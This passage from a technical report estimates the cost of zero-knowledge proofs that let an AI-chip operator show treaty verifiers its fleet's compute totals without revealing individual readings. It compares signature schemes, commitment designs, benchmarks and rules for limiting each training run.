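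The benefit is greatest for an isolated facility, where the usage proof may be almost the only thing that leaves the building. If the chips run a public chatbot, the chipmaker could sign up as a customer and read hidden messages in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can leak even when someone reruns the model to check its output. At that rate, a 256-bit key would fit in about 2,600 tokens, or one long answer.

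## What the proofs cost, for a simple total and for other rules

Keeping the signatures inside a circuit gives the operator the most privacy, but the operator must then prove 300,000 of them every month. That was infeasible ten years ago. With current software it should take a little over an hour on one processor thread, which is trivial for a fleet of 10,000 AI chips. The amount of computation matters more for rules that a sum can't express, because some of them are awkward to handle with signed commitments.

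### From ten minutes to milliseconds

The oldest timings are from 2015, when Backes and colleagues tested ADSNARK on electricity bills. A household proved what it owed for 28 days of half-hourly readings, 1,344 in all, under a tariff with five price steps. On a machine with 1 GHz processors, the proof took 18 seconds with ADSNARK's masked tags and ten and a half minutes with signature checks inside the circuit. Checking signatures in the circuit gave a smaller proof, 0.3 KB against 168 KB, which the supplier could verify in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.82.

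Backes and colleagues counted only 1,000 multiplications per signature, so their circuit for the whole month had about 1.6 million gates. According to the forum post *Efficient ECDSA signature verification using Circom*, a circuit for a single ECDSA signature, written in the circuit language Circom, had about 1.5 million constraints. The prover also needed a file of nearly 1 GB to start.

The post describes shrinking the circuit by having the prover reveal the signature's point K, so that anyone can calculate the multiples of K outside the circuit. The finished version had about 315,000 constraints, and an early outline with 200,000 took 15 seconds on a laptop. An operator of AI chips would have to be wary of this shortcut, because a rigged chip can hide a message in K.

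These figures are out of date. Frigo and shelat proved one signature in 58.8 milliseconds in 2024, and Google's *Benchmarks*, updated in October 2025, gives 16.7 milliseconds for a newer version of the same system. Both tests used a single thread.

| What the operator proves | 2024, Intel server | 2025, Apple M4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ECDSA signature | 58.8 ms | 16.7 ms |
| 2 signatures | 87.0 ms | 26.5 ms |
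| 3 signatures | 110 ms | 38.3 ms |
| 1 SHA-256 block | 10.7 ms | 5.3 ms |
| 32 blocks | 286 ms | 125 ms |

Part of the improvement comes from the faster processor. For a fleet, the time each additional signature adds matters more than the time for the first. Each additional signature adds about 11 milliseconds, down from about 26, and each additional hash block adds about 4 milliseconds, down from about 9.

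At these rates, saving the operator time is a weak reason to put a proof-friendly signature scheme in the chip. Frigo and shelat timed BBS+, one such scheme, at 10.2 milliseconds per signature on their 2024 server.

General-purpose systems are slower. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) tested 15 of them on an Apple M1 computer. The fastest, Miden, proved an ECDSA signature in 346 milliseconds with 36 MB of memory, while Barretenberg took 1.14 seconds and ProveKit 2.35 seconds. Seven of the 15 systems don't hide the secret data, which a zero-knowledge proof must do. Only ProveKit and Ligetron combined zero knowledge, resistance to quantum computers and the usual 128-bit security level, and Ligetron's proof for one signature was 12.2 MB.

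### P-384 and post-quantum signatures

NVIDIA's chips probably sign with P-384, whose signatures are harder to prove than P-256 signatures. The Circom circuit in crema-labs' *ecdsa-p384-circom* has 4.4 million constraints, about three times as many as the early P-256 circuits.

*zk-X509* (2026) found a similar ratio in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). A zkVM simulates a simple processor and proves that it ran a program correctly, so programmers can write ordinary code instead of a circuit. Three signature checks took 11.8 million processor cycles on P-256 and 47.8 million on P-384. If the ratio is also three or four in Frigo and shelat's system, Longfellow, the example fleet's proof would take three to four hours with P-384, instead of a little over one.

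Post-quantum signatures are even harder to verify inside a proof. ML-DSA's arithmetic uses a modulus of about 8.4 million, which a proof system with a different modulus has to emulate (*ZK-ACE*, 2026). ZK-ACE avoids signatures by proving knowledge of a registered secret, which takes only eleven runs of a circuit-friendly hash function. This wouldn't help with AI chips, because the operator would have to know each chip's secret and could then invent readings.

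The largest published batches come from cryptocurrencies, where thousands of participants sign and everyone else has to check the signatures. zkSecurity describes an earlier contest, ZPrize, whose entrants had seven months to write circuits for 50 ECDSA signatures. Newer projects handle far larger batches, partly because Ethereum needs a replacement for BLS signatures. Ethereum's *SNARK-Based Aggregation* explains that many BLS signatures can be merged into one, but that no known post-quantum scheme allows this. Ethereum's developers therefore want a single proof that all the signatures are valid.

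In *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation*, the developer remix7531 (2026) proved batches of signatures made with SLH-DSA, a post-quantum standard that relies only on hash functions. A batch of 512 took 20 minutes on a B200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, or about 2.3 seconds per signature. At that rate, proving the example fleet's signatures would take about eight days on one B200, or six and a half hours if each chip signed once a month.

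Signatures designed for proofs are much faster. In January 2026, leanEthereum's *leanMultisig* could process 554 signatures per second on a laptop processor. It uses XMSS, another hash-based scheme, with a circuit-friendly hash function. A version from May reached 800 per second, enough for 300,000 signatures in just over six minutes. But the chip would need an unusual signature scheme, and each XMSS key can sign only a limited number of times. These projects also assume the signatures can be public, so a fleet would need a version that hides the readings.

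### Four ways to prove the same total

The table compares four designs for the example fleet, with one reading per chip per day and all work on a single thread. The figures are estimates, because nobody has run any of these proofs at this scale.

| Design | Operator's proving time | Verifier's time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commitments, one range proof | 5 ms | 25 s | 32 MB |
| Signed commitments, a range proof for every reading | 16 min | 22 min | 1.1 GB |
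| Signed salted hashes | 19 min | 9 min | 1.3 GB |
| Signed plain readings, signatures checked in the circuit | 73 min | 41 min | 2.5 GB |

With summed commitments, the operator proves only that one 44-bit number isn't negative. A textbook range proof takes four scalar multiplications per bit. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) reports about 0.03 milliseconds for a P-256 signature, which is mostly one scalar multiplication, in its faster runs, so the range proof should take about 5 milliseconds. The verifier spends nearly all its time checking the 300,000 signatures, which takes 0.07 to 0.09 milliseconds each.

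Protecting the total against a stolen key requires a range proof for every reading. A daily reading has at most 27 binary digits, so the fleet's readings have at most 8.1 million digits in total. At the same rate, the proofs take the operator about 16 minutes. They take up 129 bytes per digit, or about 1 GB in total. Bulletproofs, a compact type of range proof, could reduce that to a few kilobytes for the whole fleet, although the verifier would still have to work through all the digits.

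With salted hashes, the operator opens 300,000 hash blocks in the circuit, which takes 19 minutes at Google's rate of about 3.9 milliseconds per additional block. With plain readings, the circuit also checks 300,000 signatures at about 10.8 milliseconds each, which brings the total to 73 minutes. At Frigo and shelat's 2024 rates, that total would have been about three hours.

These last two estimates extrapolate from published tests of at most three signatures and about 30 hash blocks, assuming that the 300,000th signature takes as long as the third. They also leave out the tags that link the signature circuit to the hash circuit, which are needed because the two circuits use different number systems.

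Leaving out the tags and doing everything modulo the curve's prime would take more time than it saved. Frigo and shelat tested a toy credential this way, with two signatures and three hash blocks, and the proof took 332 milliseconds. The two signatures account for 87 of those, so each hash block took about 80 milliseconds instead of 9. At that speed, the fleet's proof would have taken nine hours in 2024 instead of three.

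Using fewer signatures shortens proving time far more than any of these choices. If each chip signs one digest of its 30 readings at the end of the month, the circuit processes 10,000 signatures and 50,000 hash blocks, which takes about five minutes. If each chip instead signed every hourly reading, the proof would take 29 hours on one thread, or about half an hour on 64.

### Memory and splitting

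The operator couldn't put all 300,000 readings into one Longfellow proof on an ordinary computer. One signature and one hash block involve about 5,300 hidden values, so the fleet's readings would involve 1.6 billion, or about 31 GB of data. Ligero, the part of the system that commits to these values, expands them with an error-correcting code. In Frigo and shelat's test with one hash block, it expanded each row of 681 values to 8,192. At that ratio, the data would grow to about 370 GB, but the machine in their tests had only 16 GB of memory.

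Longfellow's designers told the IETF that their system works best for statements with between 10,000 and 50 million gates. The toy credential has about 276,000 gates, which suggests roughly 100,000 for one signature and one hash block. At that size, a single proof could handle about 500 readings, so the operator would produce 600 proofs. Each would need less than a gigabyte for the stretched data, and the operator could run them all in parallel on different cores.

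The subtotals must stay secret, or the verifier would learn how much work each batch of readings represents. Each proof could therefore end with a salted hash of its subtotal. One more proof, taking a few seconds, would open the 600 hashes, add up the subtotals and compare the result with L. The two sides would fix in advance which chips and days belong to which batch, so that no reading could be left out.

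Splitting increases the total size of the proofs. Frigo and shelat's proof for the toy credential is 291 KB, and Ligero's proofs grow roughly with the square root of the number of hidden values. A proof for 500 readings would therefore be a little over 4 MB, and 600 such proofs would total about 2.5 GB. The signed readings take up 24 MB, so the proofs are about a hundred times larger than the readings they hide.

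Other systems produce much smaller proofs. remix7531's proof for 512 signatures is 454 KiB, and *Lattice-based signature aggregation* mentions proofs of around 300 KB for 10,000 signatures. The example fleet produces 10,000 signatures if each chip signs once a month.

### The verifier's share

Longfellow's proofs don't save the verifier work, although zero-knowledge proofs can. In Google's tests, each additional signature adds about 6.5 milliseconds to the time it takes to check the proof, about 80 times the roughly 0.08 milliseconds it takes to check the signature directly.

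This is because Frigo and shelat left more of the work to the website, to spare the battery of the prover's phone. An AI company has plenty of computing power, so it could use a system that gives the prover more work and the verifier less. For example, the SLH-DSA proofs by remix7531 are slow to produce, but checking one takes 12 to 15 milliseconds whether it covers one signature or 512.

The case for this is stronger in a treaty with many members, because each member may insist on checking the proof for itself. But 41 minutes a month is not much work for a national agency, and 600 separate proofs are easy to spread over several processors.

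Post-quantum signatures barely slow down a verifier that checks them in the clear. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) measured 0.066 milliseconds to check an ML-DSA-65 signature and 0.106 to check one from ML-DSA-87, the most secure version. The verifier could check 300,000 of either in about half a minute at most. However, post-quantum signatures are much longer than conventional ones. At 4,627 bytes each, the ML-DSA-87 signatures would take up 1.4 GB a month, or 46 MB if each chip signed only once a month.

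### Compared with the cost of the fleet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. The example fleet does about a quarter as much work in a month, which would cost $14 million to $29 million at the same price per operation. The proof takes a little over an hour on one processor thread, which costs well under a dollar.

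The slowest option, proving 300,000 SLH-DSA signatures, would take about 200 hours on a B200. That is only about 0.003 per cent of the 7.2 million hours that the fleet's chips run each month.

If the verifier wants only a monthly total, signed commitments would save the operator only about an hour of computing a month, so proving time is a weak argument for them. However, the timings don't include the work of writing and auditing the large circuit for plain readings.

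### Rules that are still sums

To count older chips at half weight, the verifier multiplies the signed commitments from the new chips to get P₁ and those from the older chips to get P₂. It then calculates P₁² · P₂, which is a commitment to twice the weighted total, and the operator proves that the committed number is less than 2L. This rule takes one more multiplication than the simple total.

Each reading can also have its own weight, like the prices in an electricity bill. In *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering*, a bill with 168 prices took up 212 KB. The theoretical minimum for that protocol is 89 KB, or 531 bytes per reading, about five times as much as in the example fleet.

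A limit on every seven-day period can also be checked using sums. A 30-day month contains 24 such periods, and the verifier can multiply the commitments in each one. The operator then supplies 24 range proofs, which take about a tenth of a second. A cap on any chip's daily usage requires one range proof per reading, with the cap as the upper bound.

With signed plain readings, all these rules are simple additions to the circuit and take very little proving time compared with the signatures, although every new rule requires a new version of the circuit.

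### Rules that need the readings themselves

Other rules require calculations that commitments don't support. For example, a rule might use the fleet's busiest day to set next month's limit. The operator then has to prove that a hidden number M is the largest of the daily totals. It can do this by showing that M minus each total is never negative and that these differences multiply to zero. If the totals are 3, 4 and 2, the correct M is 4, and the differences are 1, 0 and 2, which multiply to 0. If the operator claims that M is 5, the differences are 2, 1 and 3, which multiply to 6, so the proof fails.

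The verifier can't multiply the numbers hidden in Pedersen commitments, so the totals have to go into a circuit. The circuit takes v and r as hidden inputs and checks that g^v · h^r equals the signed commitment. On an elliptic curve, this check takes about as much work as checking a signature, because the circuit has to process all 256 bits of r.

This is not a problem for the busiest day, because the verifier first multiplies each day's 10,000 commitments together and the circuit opens only the 30 products. At about 11 milliseconds each, the openings take about a third of a second.

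A rule about individual chips is different. If a treaty allows each chip to run above 80 per cent of its capacity on no more than three days a month, the circuit has to compare every reading with the threshold and count the days for each chip. Opening 300,000 Pedersen commitments for this purpose would take nearly an hour. The operator would do almost as much work as with plain readings, so the chip's commitments would bring little benefit.

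The salted-hash and plain-reading designs don't need this extra step, because the readings are already in the circuit. The rule itself adds little to the proof. The tariff Backes and colleagues tested needs 36 multiplications per reading for each price step, or 180 for five steps, far fewer than an ECDSA check.

### Linking commitments to a circuit

There is a cheaper way to get committed readings into a circuit, known as commit-and-prove. The operator doesn't open the commitments inside the circuit. It gives the circuit the plain numbers and proves separately that they match the commitments. ADSNARK's tags and the signed polynomial commitments in VerITAS have the same purpose. For Pedersen commitments, a random weighted sum will do:

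1. The operator gives the circuit its readings and a random mask s, and the proof system fixes these inputs. It also sends the verifier a Pedersen commitment C₀ to s with the blinding value r₀.
2. The verifier picks a random weight for each reading.
3. The operator sends S, which is s plus the weighted sum of the readings, and R, which is r₀ plus the weighted sum of the blinding values.
4. The verifier raises each signed commitment to its weight, multiplies the results together with C₀, and checks that the product is g^S · h^R.
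5. The operator proves that the readings and the mask in the circuit also give S.

In the toy group, the commitments 12 and 6 hide readings of 3 and 4, with blinding values of 5 and 2. The mask is 6 and its blinding value is 1, so C₀ = 2^6 · 3^1, which leaves a remainder of 8. If the verifier picks the weights 2 and 5, then S = 6 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 32, which is 10 when numbers wrap around at 11. Similarly, R = 1 + 2 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 21, which is also 10. The verifier calculates 8 · 12^2 · 6^5 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as for 2^10 · 3^10.

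If the operator gave the circuit a reading of 2 instead of 3, the circuit would produce S = 8 and the check would fail. Since the operator doesn't know the weights when it chooses its inputs, it can't pick false readings whose errors cancel out. The mask prevents the verifier from learning anything about the readings from S.

The circuit and the commitments usually wrap around at different primes, but this needn't cause a problem. With 128-bit weights, the weighted sum of 300,000 daily readings has at most 174 bits, so a mask large enough to hide the sum can be added without the result wrapping around in either system.

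The link needs one multiplication per reading in the circuit, plus 27 constraints to show that the reading is in range. The whole fleet needs 8.4 million constraints, which fit in a single Longfellow proof that the operator could probably produce in a minute or two. This proof would also replace the 300,000 separate range proofs. The verifier's part takes no longer than checking the signatures.

This looks like the best version of the commitment design for a fleet that may face new rules, but nobody seems to have built it for AI chips.

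### Tariffs with curves

Electricity suppliers wanted complicated tariffs before anyone had fast general-purpose circuits. In their first scheme, Rial and Danezis had the supplier sign every line of a tariff table. A price that follows a curve can't go into such a table directly, but the supplier can describe each stretch of the curve with a polynomial and sign its coefficients. Each additional coefficient makes the household's proof longer.

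Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss (2016), in *Privacy-preserving smart metering revisited*, removed this dependence. The supplier makes a polynomial commitment to each stretch of the curve and signs it together with the consumption range and the time of day to which it applies. For each reading, the household proves in zero knowledge that:

1. it has a meter's signature on the reading,
2. it has the supplier's signature on one of the committed polynomials,
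3. the reading lies within the range and the time slot covered by that signature, and
4. the hidden price is the value of that polynomial at the hidden reading.

The last step uses the fact that if p(3) = 10, then p(x) − 10 is divisible by x − 3. For example, if p(x) = x² + 1, the quotient is x + 3. The household proves that such a quotient exists, and a commitment to the quotient is the same size whether p has two coefficients or two hundred.

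A compute treaty could use such a curve to discourage large bursts of work, such as by counting a chip's operations more heavily the closer the chip runs to full capacity. The meter only signs its readings, as in the plain design. But the household has to repeat its proof for every reading, and the proof depends on a signature scheme that suits this kind of proof. ECDSA does not.

Rial and colleagues also extended the scheme to households with several meters. The supplier signs a list of the meters for the billing period, and the household reveals only the combined bill. A fleet's proof has the same structure, with an agreed list of chips and one secret total.

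Today a general-purpose circuit is probably simpler. The two sides could also write the rule as an ordinary program and run it in a zkVM, so that diplomats' technical staff could read the rule without knowing how circuits work. The proof would take longer, and the operator would have to choose a zkVM that hides its inputs.

### A limit for each training run

The EU's threshold applies to the training of a single model, so a verifier may want a limit for each training run instead of one for the fleet. If the operator says publicly which chips worked on which run, the verifier can multiply the commitments for each run separately, but this reveals the size and timing of every run.

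To keep this secret, the operator can give each reading a hidden label in the circuit. With 20 runs, each reading gets 20 switches, of which exactly one is on, and the circuit adds the reading to the matching run's total. This takes 40 constraints per reading, or 12 million for the fleet. The operator then proves that each of the 20 totals is under the limit. (A chip that changes runs in the middle of a day would have to report more often.)

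Proving the arithmetic is easier than checking which run each chip was working on. A usage counter doesn't record this, so the labels come from the operator. The operator could label one run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP as ten runs of 5 × 10^24, and every total would pass the check. To prevent this, the verifier needs evidence of how data moved between chips, such as the logs that Petrie and Aarne's Interlock would keep.

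Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would get that evidence from the training itself, by hashing intermediate results and tapping the network. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, before the cost of the proofs. Most of the increase would come from making the GPUs deterministic, so that a repeated calculation gives the same result down to the last bit.
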